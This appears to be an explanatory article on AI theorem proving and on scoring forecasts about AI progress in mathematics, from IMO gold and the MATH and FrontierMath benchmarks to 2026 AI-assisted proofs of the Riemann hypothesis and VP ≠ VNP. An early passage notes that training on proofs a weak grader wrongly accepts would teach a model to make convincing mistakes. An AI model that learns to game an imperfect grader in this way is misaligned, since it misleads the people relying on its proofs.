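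The start-up Harmonic announced later that month that its system Aristotle had also solved five of the six problems, with formal proofs in Lean. But working in prose had advantages, because far more mathematics exists in ordinary language than in Lean, and nobody had to translate the problems.

Prose proofs are also shorter than formal ones because they can skip routine details, which gives a model fewer chances to go wrong. Polu and Sutskever estimated that a Metamath proof is 10 to 20 times as long as the informal original, and a Lean proof one to three times as long. If a model has a 0.9 probability of getting each step right, a 20-step proof takes about 8 attempts on average, a 40-step proof about 68, and a 200-step proof more than a billion. This calculation exaggerates the advantage of prose, because the small steps of a formal proof are usually easier to guess.

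The disadvantage is that mistakes can go unnoticed, which does the most damage on the hardest problems. Suppose a grader accepts every correct proof and 5% of the incorrect ones. If half of a model's proofs are correct, about one in 20 of the accepted proofs is wrong. If the problems are so hard that only 1% of its proofs are correct, about five in six of the accepted proofs are wrong, and training on them would mostly teach the model to make convincing mistakes.

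Developers have responded by improving the graders. *MaxProof*, from the Chinese AI company MiniMax, describes training one model to check proofs and another to write and revise them. MiniMax's M3 model passed the gold threshold on the problems from the 2025 IMO and the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, though the IMO problems were already public by then.

### Who named the method in advance

Several researchers described the right method years before it worked. In 2016, Alemi and colleagues wrote that autoformalization, the automatic translation of mathematical texts into formal language, would provide training data for provers, and that better provers would in turn help with the translation. Christian Szegedy, a Google researcher on that project, made this the central idea of a 2020 paper, *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*.

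AlphaProof partly confirmed the idea that provers could learn from automatically translated mathematics. It trained on translated problems but found its own proofs instead of learning from translated ones. In 2025, systems that wrote their proofs in prose reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad without translation into a formal language.

In 2020, Polu and Sutskever came closer to AlphaProof's design. They compared theorem proving to Go because in both, a program can check success automatically and generate its own training data. They also proposed to "keep training on proofs generated by the prover" so that it would improve continuously. This is the core of the loop that AlphaProof used four years later. They did not predict when the prover would reach any particular level.

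In 2019, a group of researchers announced the IMO Grand Challenge, which was to build an AI that could win gold by reading problems and writing proofs in Lean. This was more a contest rule than a forecast, but it reflected a common view that machines would do serious mathematics in formal language. AlphaProof's success strengthened that view. Lemmata's *alphaproof and the imo*, a blog post from before the 2025 contest, suggested that AlphaProof might be easier to scale up because it had a formal verifier, and that it might surprise people at the contest. Instead, the surprise came from systems that wrote proofs in prose. Google DeepMind had hinted at this in 2024, when it mentioned that it had also tried a prose system on that year's problems, with promising results.

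In March 2025, Douglas, a physicist at Harvard, predicted that even a "supersmart AI mathematician" might well use proof assistants, for the same reasons people do. The forecast has held up well, as the November 2026 Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows. A grader can read the few pages of a contest solution, but no person could check the millions of lines in this proof.

Most of these people were building the systems they described, so their forecasts were partly plans. Other people's plans failed, and few people remember those. Still, a forecaster in 2020 could have read a correct outline of AlphaProof in a published paper. The outline included no estimate of how much computing and training the method would need, so the forecaster could not have used it to predict a date.

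Systems that wrote their proofs in prose, without a perfect verifier, reached gold in the same month as the system that wrote its proofs in Lean. Underestimating what a learning system can do with a perfect verifier therefore does not fully explain why later forecasts were too cautious. Such a verifier was not essential at this level, though contest problems are still much easier to grade than most research.

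### What the advocates of heuristics had right

Newell, Shaw and Simon were right in the 1950s that a prover has to be selective. The Logic Theorist had a rule for skipping dissimilar theorems, and sixty years later Alemi and colleagues used a neural network for the same purpose. The systematic procedures that Wang preferred are also still in use, since AlphaGeometry relies on a rule-based engine for every deduction.

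Earlier researchers lacked a practical way for a program to acquire good heuristics. Simon knew that programs could learn, but the Logic Theorist had only one chapter of theorems to work on. GPT-f trained on about three million proof steps, and AlphaGeometry on 100 million synthetic proofs. GPT-f also needed about 20,000 hours of modern GPU time for each round of learning from its own searches. No one could have trained a program this way in 1958, or in 1996, when McCune was still adjusting EQP's settings between runs.

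Lighthill's claim that people would always have to supply the guidance seemed sound while these resources were missing. AlphaGeometry is a clear counterexample. People wrote its deduction rules and designed its training, but its model learned which points to add to a diagram without training on any human proofs.

The change was hard to see from outside the laboratories. In Nguyễn's May 2025 thread, a contributor to a project that had tested both kinds of prover complained that machine learning had so far moved "at the pace of a ox cart" for people who used proof assistants. Nguyễn suggested that the systems behind the benchmark scores needed too much computing power for ordinary users to reproduce the results. Both were describing the tools they could use themselves. The first IMO gold for AI came two months later.

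## Forecasts of contests and benchmarks scored, 2016 to 2026

While researchers were building the systems that reached IMO gold, other people were forecasting when such systems would succeed. Their forecasts gave dates or probabilities for particular contests and benchmarks (fixed sets of problems for comparing AI models), so they are fairly easy to score. Most predicted slower progress than occurred. How far off they were depended on who was forecasting, how far ahead they were looking and how much thought they gave the question.

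### The MATH benchmark

MATH is a benchmark of problems from mathematics contests. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on it by June 30 of each of the next four years. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for a $5,000 prize pool. They predicted 12.7% for June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%, as Steinhardt recounts in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023).

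The forecasters had expected some progress beyond the record of 7%, but a language model called Minerva raised it to 50% around the deadline. They were much too confident, since this result was at the far end of the range they had considered possible. The website's design may have contributed to the error. One participant recalled that an early version limited how wide a range people could enter. It also displayed the current score, which he suspected had lowered uninformed guesses.

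In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following June and explained his reasons. The score in June 2023 was 69.6%. He had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower, so he slightly overestimated progress. Metaculus users made similar forecasts and did about as well. Steinhardt also foresaw most of the sources of improvement, although he forgot that developers would train larger models on more data.

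Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH that year, but the result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, was far outside their range for the second year in a row. They missed in the same direction both times.

The MATH results also show how much a question's rules can affect whether a forecast is scored as correct. Soon after the 2023 deadline, GPT-4 scored 84.3% with a tool that let it run computer code. The forecasting questions excluded calculators, because a program can solve some contest problems by trying a thousand possible answers. A forecast of 84% for that summer would therefore have been scored as wrong, even though AI could reach that score with a code tool.

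### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, debated whether AI would advance smoothly or in sudden jumps. They looked for a near-term event on which they disagreed and settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by the end of 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

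Yudkowsky won when two companies' models reached the gold standard in July 2025, but one event that both he and Christiano had thought unlikely cannot settle their disagreement about AI progress. Yudkowsky had given it twice Christiano's probability, so the result doubles the odds that his view is the better one, provided the two probabilities followed from their views. If no AI had reached gold, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by a factor of only about 1.1 (0.92/0.84).

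In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered the same question, tried to persuade one another and revised their forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold by the time it did, and the experts in the field gave 8.6%. Both groups' median dates therefore fell after 2025.

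The superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50%. The difference between the two groups looks small, but it is clearer under the logarithmic score because the experts gave the event almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did.

The experts also did better on three benchmarks:

- On MATH, they gave a 21.4% probability to the result that occurred, compared with 9.3% for superforecasters.
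- On MMLU, the figures were 25% and 7.2%.
- On QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension, they were 43.5% and 20.1%.

Some of this advantage may have come from following the news. In the first stage of the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. Minerva had reached 50% around the time those forecasts were due, and Steinhardt thinks many superforecasters had not taken it into account. Experts were more likely to have heard of it. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the later stage, after one participant cited Steinhardt's results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress", but the new forecasts were still too low.

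Experts in both AI and climate technology expected more progress than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. On the tournament's climate technology questions, both groups expected too much progress. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Discounting optimistic forecasts because of the climate results would have made the AI forecasts worse.

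People who could keep updating their forecasts had an easier task. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money market about the end of 2025, stood at 45% at one point. When Google DeepMind announced its silver-medal result in July 2024, one user commented, "It's over". The tournament's forecasters had to stop revising their answers almost two years before that.

### The survey of AI researchers

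AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, by AI Impacts, lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The organizers contact people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. In 2023 they offered $50 for taking part, and 15% of those they reached responded (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Authors with more than 1,000 citations were about two-thirds as likely to respond as the average author.

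Three items concern mathematics. They ask when it will be feasible for AI to do the following:

- **Putnam contest:** Perform as well as the best human entrants in this competition for university students.
- **Publishable theorems:** Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish, "including generating the theorems to prove".
- **Long-unsolved problems:** Solve one problem from a list such as the Millennium Prize Problems "without more input from humans".

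A task is "feasible" when one of the best-resourced laboratories could build an AI to do it within a year if it chose to. In October 2023 the combined forecast gave an even chance that proving publishable theorems would be feasible by 2045, and solving a long-unsolved problem by 2050. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) lists the tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years. The Putnam contest is not among them, so respondents expected AI to match the best entrants by 2033.

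Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the median date for solving a Millennium-type problem was about 2054 in the December 2024 round. That is four years later than in the 2023 round, even though AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry came within a point of IMO gold between the two. The shift may be noise, because each item in the 2023 survey had only about 250 answers and the two rounds had different respondents. But the surveys show no sign that the IMO result made AI researchers expect harder mathematics sooner.

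Comparisons across all four rounds need care. The item on long-unsolved problems was new in 2023. The other two date from 2016, and the organizers made only minor edits to the descriptions of older tasks before the 2022 round. In 2023 they also began contacting authors from six publication venues instead of two. This apparently made little difference, because authors from the original two had opinions very similar to those of the other authors.

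Respondents' forecasts changed slowly until ChatGPT appeared. They gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, though it moved later for 11 of them.

The Riemann proof came 24 years before the 2050 date and 28 years before the 2054 one. Alpöge's guidance may disqualify the proof, because the item rules out further human input. Even so, the forecast would be decades too late unless removing that guidance proved very difficult. A laboratory that can produce such a proof could presumably also match the best Putnam entrants, so the Putnam forecast was also at least seven years too late. The publishable-theorems item is harder to judge, because the AI also has to think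 of the theorems.

### What the survey's dates are made of

Analysts calculated the survey's forecast dates, such as 2050, from respondents' answers about probability. The organizers asked half the respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone, and the other half for the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The analysts then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging depend on judgment calls.

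The form of the question has a large effect on forecasts. Respondents who named years gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task within 17 years, while those who gave probabilities for set dates put the even chance at 34 years. Asking for probabilities may also hide short timelines. In 2023 the earliest date offered was 2033, so a respondent who expected a milestone in three years could only give a high probability that it would happen within ten, and the probabilities for earlier years had to be estimated from a fitted curve.

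Respondents also contradicted one another on questions that seem equivalent. In the 2023 survey, they gave machines an even chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but an even chance of being able to do every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates should be close. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post about this gap, considers several explanations, finds none completely satisfactory, and suggests that most AI researchers don't have clear and self-consistent predictions about the future of AI. A date such as 2054 may therefore reflect little more than a feeling that the milestone is a long way off.

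Survey results depend on who is asked as well as on differences in wording, such as the expert panel's looser question about Millennium problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, so a different sample of experts could easily have produced a different median.

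### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of extremely difficult problems whose answers a program can check. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited its followers to predict what the best score would be a year later. Their median forecast was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, reviewed these forecasts with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

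The 421 respondents were unusual in that most were early in their careers and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Respondents with such short timelines predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest, but they were no more accurate.

Respondents also had recent information. The survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, and *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) notes that OpenAI announced its o3 model during that time. o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so someone who answered in January had less than half as far to extrapolate as someone who answered in early December.

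The FrontierMath forecast was also among the forecasters' most accurate. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, they predicted 62% and the score was 82%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, they predicted 60% and the score was 72.6%. They were too optimistic about SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, where they predicted 88% and models reached 80.9%. As a group, they had a reasonable sense of one year's progress but erred in both directions, so the near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck.

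Forecasts for the end of 2026 were much less accurate. Benjamin Todd, a writer who had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, joined the expert panel that August. He predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. His 2026 forecast was higher than most of the panel's, but lower than what AI Digest's respondents, forecasting several months before him, had predicted for the end of 2025.

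In October 2026 Todd scored his own and other people's forecasts. Three of the five formal forecasts he counted fell within his stated range, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. Besides FrontierMath, he had missed on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. He had predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year earlier.

Todd did better at predicting the length of tasks that AI can complete, which the evaluator METR measures by how long they take a person. Most forecasters expected models to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, but models reached that level in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which still looked about right in October.

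He had also given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027. He says he expected a larger gap between difficult problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that require new ideas. Many people shared that expectation, which was about mathematics as much as AI.

Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and AI experts less, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. He suggested that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. He chose the forecasts himself and reviewed them informally, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

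### The forecasts side by side

| When made | Forecasters | What they predicted | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Hypermind forecasters | Best MATH score by June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| November 2021 | Christiano | Chance of IMO gold by end of 2025 | 8% | Gold in July 2025 |
| November 2021 | Yudkowsky | Chance of IMO gold by end of 2025 | At least 16% | Gold in July 2025 |
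| July 2022 | Steinhardt | Best MATH score by June 2023 | Slightly above 69.6% | 69.6% |
| June to October 2022 | Superforecasters | Chance of IMO gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | Gold in July 2025 |
| June to October 2022 | Domain experts | Chance of IMO gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | Gold in July 2025 |
| October 2023 | AI researchers | AI matches the best Putnam entrants | By 2033 | Feasible by 2026 |
| October 2023 | AI researchers | AI routinely proves publishable theorems it thought of | 2045 | Unclear |
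| October 2023 | AI researchers | AI solves a long-unsolved problem | 2050 | November 2026, with some human guidance |
| December 2024 | AI researchers | AI solves a long-unsolved problem | About 2054 | November 2026, with some human guidance |
| November 2024 to January 2025 | AI Digest respondents | Best FrontierMath score by end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| August 2025 or later | Todd | Best FrontierMath score by end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |

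The two accurate forecasts looked about a year ahead and came from people who had recently seen a big jump in the score. The largest errors, measured in years, came from researchers who answered a few questions about distant milestones in the middle of a long survey. But a short horizon did not guarantee accuracy, since Hypermind's forecasters were badly wrong about MATH when looking only ten months ahead.

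The rows are also not independent. Four of them concern the same IMO result, and two rounds of the survey missed the same proof.

### Why the forecasts were too slow

Todd attributes his errors partly to the weight he gave an older, slower trend. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace would last. He often predicted something halfway between the two trends, but the faster one continued.

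Suppose, for example, that a quantity has been doubling every year and then starts to quadruple every year. After two years it is 16 times as large, while the old trend would have made it 4 times as large. A forecaster who takes the midpoint of the two trends on a logarithmic scale predicts 8 times, which is too low by a factor of 2. After four years the same method is too low by a factor of 4. Taking the midpoint is reasonable because bursts of progress often end, but if the faster growth continues, the error grows with the length of the forecast.

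AI Digest's respondents made a similar mistake about revenue. Many of them assumed that the leading AI companies' revenue would double or triple in 2025, as in earlier years, but it grew almost fivefold. Their median forecast was $16 billion a year, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They underestimated this growth even though they expected AI to transform the world within 15 years.

Todd's other error was to read benchmark scores on a linear scale, when a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Early progress on a hard benchmark looks negligible because almost every problem is still out of reach. The calculation for long proofs in the previous section shows the same pattern, with steady improvement in each step having little effect at first and a large effect later.

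A score cannot keep doubling as it approaches 100%, so a better scale is the odds, the number of problems solved for each one unsolved. A score of 2% is odds of about 0.02, 40.7% is 0.69 and 94% is 15.7. FrontierMath's odds rose about 34-fold between the pre-o3 score and the end of 2025, then another 23-fold by September 2026. On this scale, the jump from 41% to 94% continued the previous year's progress. A forecaster extrapolating the first period's gain of 39 percentage points could have expected about 29 more in the next nine months, for a score of 70%.

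There are also signs that some forecasters gave their forecasts little thought, though this is harder to prove. Todd calls his formal forecasts rushed. In 2022, informal conversations gave Steinhardt the impression that AI experts underestimated progress even more than the Hypermind forecasters did. But experts who made formal forecasts in the tournament, with some money at stake, did better than the superforecasters. Steinhardt thinks the extra effort explains part of the difference, though experts who volunteer for a tournament may also be better forecasters than other experts.

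### Would a simple trend line have done better?

The tournament's organizers compared the forecasters with two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Over the 38 resolved questions, individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either rule. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

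The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change is hard to beat on such questions. The IMO and the three AI benchmarks made up only four of the 38 questions, so the overall result mostly reflects other subjects and is weak evidence that AI forecasters should replace judgment with trend extrapolation.

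The no-change rule beat the superforecasters on average, but it would often have done very badly on the AI questions. It would have predicted 7% on MATH for June 2022, which was further from the actual score than Hypermind's 12.7%. It would have given IMO gold a probability of zero, and the superforecasters made nearly the same mistake by giving it 2.3%.

Extending the trend is a better method, but the forecaster has to choose which trend to extend. No AI had ever won IMO gold, so there was no series of past results to use. MATH had one in 2022, but extending it would have produced a forecast that was too high. The score had risen from 7% to 50% in about a year, and another year at that pace, measured in either percentage points or odds, gives 93%. The actual score was 69.6%, and Steinhardt's judgment came much closer.

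Forecasts for FrontierMath depend just as heavily on the starting point. A forecaster at the end of 2025 could have extended the past year's growth in odds by nine months. Measuring that growth from the 2% score just before o3 gives a forecast of 91% for September 2026, close to the actual 94%. Measuring it from o3's 24%, announced only weeks later, gives 55%. The data available at the time gave no basis for choosing between the two starting points.

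## Open problems solved by AI in 2026 and what had been forecast

In 2026 AI systems began settling questions that nobody had been able to answer, unlike benchmark problems, whose writers already know the answers. The systems went from research questions set as a test to the Riemann hypothesis in about nine months. Almost no published forecast predicted such fast progress.

### From ten test questions to the Navier–Stokes equations

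In February 2026, a group of mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten questions that had come up in their own research. They knew the answers but kept them encrypted for about a week so that no model could find them online. The best AI systems answered about half. In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, had bet at three to one that by 2030 AI would not produce papers as good as the best of 2025, unaided and at a similar cost. Early in 2026, before AI had solved any of the famous problems, he said he expected to lose.

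AI systems then settled two well-known conjectures. The unit distance conjecture, settled in May, is about how many pairs of points, out of n in a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. The Jacobian conjecture, settled in July, is about whether a simple condition on a set of polynomials guarantees that other polynomials can undo them.

In August Anthropic reported that Claude had attempted the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero), apart from some that mathematicians understand well, lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2. Claude did not prove this, but it increased the share of these zeros that mathematicians can prove are on the line. It tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 subordinate copies of itself check its work. Anthropic said the person supervising Claude mostly sent encouragement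 such as "keep going". Two of the company's mathematicians then examined the result.

In August, Scientific American quoted the number theorist James Maynard as seeing "no pathway for any of these approaches to deal with the actual Riemann hypothesis". Even if Claude had raised the share to 100%, there could still have been a few exceptions among the infinitely many zeros. Maynard was probably right about those approaches, since the proof that came three months later used a different one. Readers who concluded that AI was nowhere near a proof went beyond what he had said.

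The first Millennium Prize Problem that AI solved concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The question was whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that some quantity, such as speed, becomes infinite in a finite time. On September 3 the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote on the social network Mastodon that a mainly AI-generated solution was an "increasingly realistic scenario". OpenAI announced such a solution five days later.

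The day before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, released proofs of blowup for several related equations. They built on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed without AI. The method repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying ripples to a flow, and the larger motion amplifies each set of ripples until they dominate (Tao, 2026). Alpöge and Buckmaster extended the method using several companies' AI models, but Buckmaster credited Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the ideas that made their work possible. He also called the events of that week "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", referring to the 1997 chess match (De Toffoli and Duede, *After Math*, 2026).

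OpenAI's result came with a Lean proof, but in October Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). A computer can therefore confirm the theorem without checking the argument that people read. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a solution that Williams describes as stronger than OpenAI's. It shows that a fluid can blow up even without an outside force.

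The expert panel had forecast a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040, and the September result met that condition.

### Hundreds of results in one day

The 722 papers that OpenAI released on October 6 contained 377 results, by the count in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Almost all the results came from giving a model a simple prompt. People chose the problems but did little to guide the search for most of the results.

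The release included two different proofs of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros stay at least some fixed distance from the edges of the strip that contains them. Before October, nobody had ruled out zeros arbitrarily close to an edge. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the new bound puts every zero within 3/8 of the central line. He thought this already had most of the full hypothesis's implications for number theory.

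The October bound still limits the error in estimates of how many primes there are much less tightly than the Riemann hypothesis would. A standard formula predicts the number of primes up to x. The October bound, which puts every zero within 3/8 of the line, means the formula's error is at most about x^(7/8), ignoring smaller factors. The Riemann hypothesis, which puts every zero on the line, would reduce that to about x^(1/2). There are about 280 trillion primes below 10^16, and for that count the October bound allows an error of around 100 trillion, while the Riemann hypothesis would allow only around 100 million.

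### Who supplied which idea in the Riemann proof

Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann proof runs from October 6, the day of OpenAI's release, to November 16. One of OpenAI's arguments reminded him of the mathematician Sergei Stepanov's method of proving a version of the Riemann hypothesis for finite number systems.

Stepanov's method puts an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that equals zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, so the equation has at most D solutions. The limit is much lower if the polynomial vanishes to a high order at each solution, as (x − 2)^10 does at x = 2, because each solution then counts as several of the D roots. If a polynomial of degree 1,000 vanishes to order 10 at every solution, there are at most 100 solutions.

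This order is called multiplicity, and mathematicians find it by differentiating the polynomial. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so the method had no obvious equivalent for the ordinary primes. Alpöge and Claude replaced multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries. Claude proposed that for a sum over primes up to X, the chain should have about √X lifts, or about 1,000 for primes up to a million. Alpöge wrote that this one line would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

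| Contribution | Who made it, by Alpöge's account |
|---|---|
| An argument resembling Stepanov's method, without multiplicity | OpenAI's October release |
| Recognizing the resemblance, and combining two ideas in a simplified "toy" problem | Alpöge |
| Finding the real problem's counterpart to the toy problem | Alpöge |
| Trying chains of theta lifts | Alpöge and Claude together |
| The length of the chain | Claude |
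| Much of the advanced theory needed to make the chain work | Claude |
| The Lean proof | Alpöge and Claude together |

The chain leads to an upper limit on a weighted count of primes over long ranges, such as from a million to a billion. Naskręcki (2026) explains how the rest follows in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. A zero to the right of the central line would push the count above that limit somewhere, so there are no zeros there. The zeros are also symmetric about the line, so a zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6. This means there are none to the left either. The last two steps use well-understood methods, and nearly all the difficulty is in proving the limit.

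In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone. He points out that Alpöge spent months working with the model and did not simply type "Solve Riemann". The table supports him on the early stages, when Alpöge chose the direction. But Claude's August attempt is the only evidence of what it could do on this problem without such guidance, and by November it had OpenAI's results to build on and was probably a stronger model.

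The division of credit also depends on the account of one participant, Alpöge. Claude compiled the timeline, and Alpöge warned that his own descriptions of the parts he understood least might make no sense. He works for Anthropic, which sells Claude and had gone public the day before his announcement. He denied that this explained the timing. Anyone with enough computing power can check whether the proof is correct without relying on his account.

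### Checking 17 million lines

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had set out four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof, in the Xena post that warned about misstated theorems. Volunteers answered all four within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by it? It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
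2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. Does it prove that statement? Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. Could it be exploiting a bug in Lean? Several checkers, written independently in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

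Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, compiled all 175,187 files himself, then checked the proof with Lean's kernel and an independent one. The independent kernel checked 1,484,729 definitions and theorems and found no errors (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), some of the longest runs had still not finished on November 22, but no check had rejected the proof.

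On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. They also posted a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. Both prove the same five theorems. The next day Rubinstein reported that the shorter version had passed all six checkers he used, in a run of about five hours.

The original length therefore came mostly from haste and is weak evidence of how hard the theorem is. Alpöge had written that an attempt to put the argument into prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. According to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), he later called that number a "joke", and the real figure is about 60,000.

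A claimed proof released on the same day shows the value of formal checking. Alessandro Masullo had worked for years without AI on the 940-page manuscript, which a colleague posted early because of Alpöge's announcement. Readers using AI models reported problems within hours, and about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the manuscript into Lean. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the whole argument depends on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

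### VP ≠ VNP, three days later

On November 23 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, and researchers had long regarded it as an easier problem to try first.

Valiant's conjecture concerns two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number. For a two-by-two grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, the formulas have many more terms but still differ only in their signs. Determinants are easy to compute because the minus signs allow shortcuts. Valiant conjectured that permanents have no such shortcut, and that the number of additions and multiplications needed for an n-by-n grid therefore eventually exceeds n², n³ and every other fixed power of n.

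Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations grows at least as fast as n^(c(ln n)^(1/3)) for some positive constant c, and OpenAI's gives a slightly weaker bound, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The exponent grows without limit, which is enough to prove the conjecture, but it grows very slowly. If c were 1, it would reach 2 when n is about 3,000 and 3 only when n is about 500 billion. The best known method takes about 2^n operations, so how hard the permanent is to compute remains largely unknown.

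Both proofs end with diagonalization, the kind of argument Turing used when he gave a program its own text as input. Neither uses geometric complexity theory, an approach that mathematicians had developed largely to attack this question.

Anthropic's 70-page paper lists Claude as its only author and comes with 73,000 lines of Lean, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). OpenAI's paper appeared less than four hours later with 440,000 lines. No mathematician had yet read either proof in full. An author line doesn't show how much people guided the work, but nobody has described a human contribution comparable to Alpöge's. This makes it harder to argue that AI still needs a gifted mathematician's help to solve such problems.

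People can also get new results from publicly available models. On the same day, Khanna, Putterman and Song posted a faster algorithm for a basic network problem, finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point. They wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas, which they then verified and simplified. Aaronson's wife, also a computer scientist, had spent about two years on the problem.

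### How the forecasts moved

In July the median Metaculus forecast for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was in the 2040s. Four months later, a week before the announcement, it was 2035, as Mowshowitz shows. OpenAI's October release justified some of that shift, but the forecast was still years too late.

Outsiders also lacked information. Alpöge and Claude finished the proof six weeks after the first item on their timeline, and only a small group knew how well the work was going. A forecaster who read every published paper would have seen the quasi-Riemann result and then nothing until the proof appeared. Forecasters can allow for unseen work by giving more probability to early dates. Doing so matters more as AI companies do more of their research with unreleased models.

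An AI forecaster did worse than the crowd. Mowshowitz reproduces an answer in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within 40 days and called any forecast above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. The Metaculus median implied roughly a 50% chance within nine years. Assuming a constant chance per day, that gives about 0.8% for 40 days, which is about 16 times Claude's figure and above its 0.5% limit.

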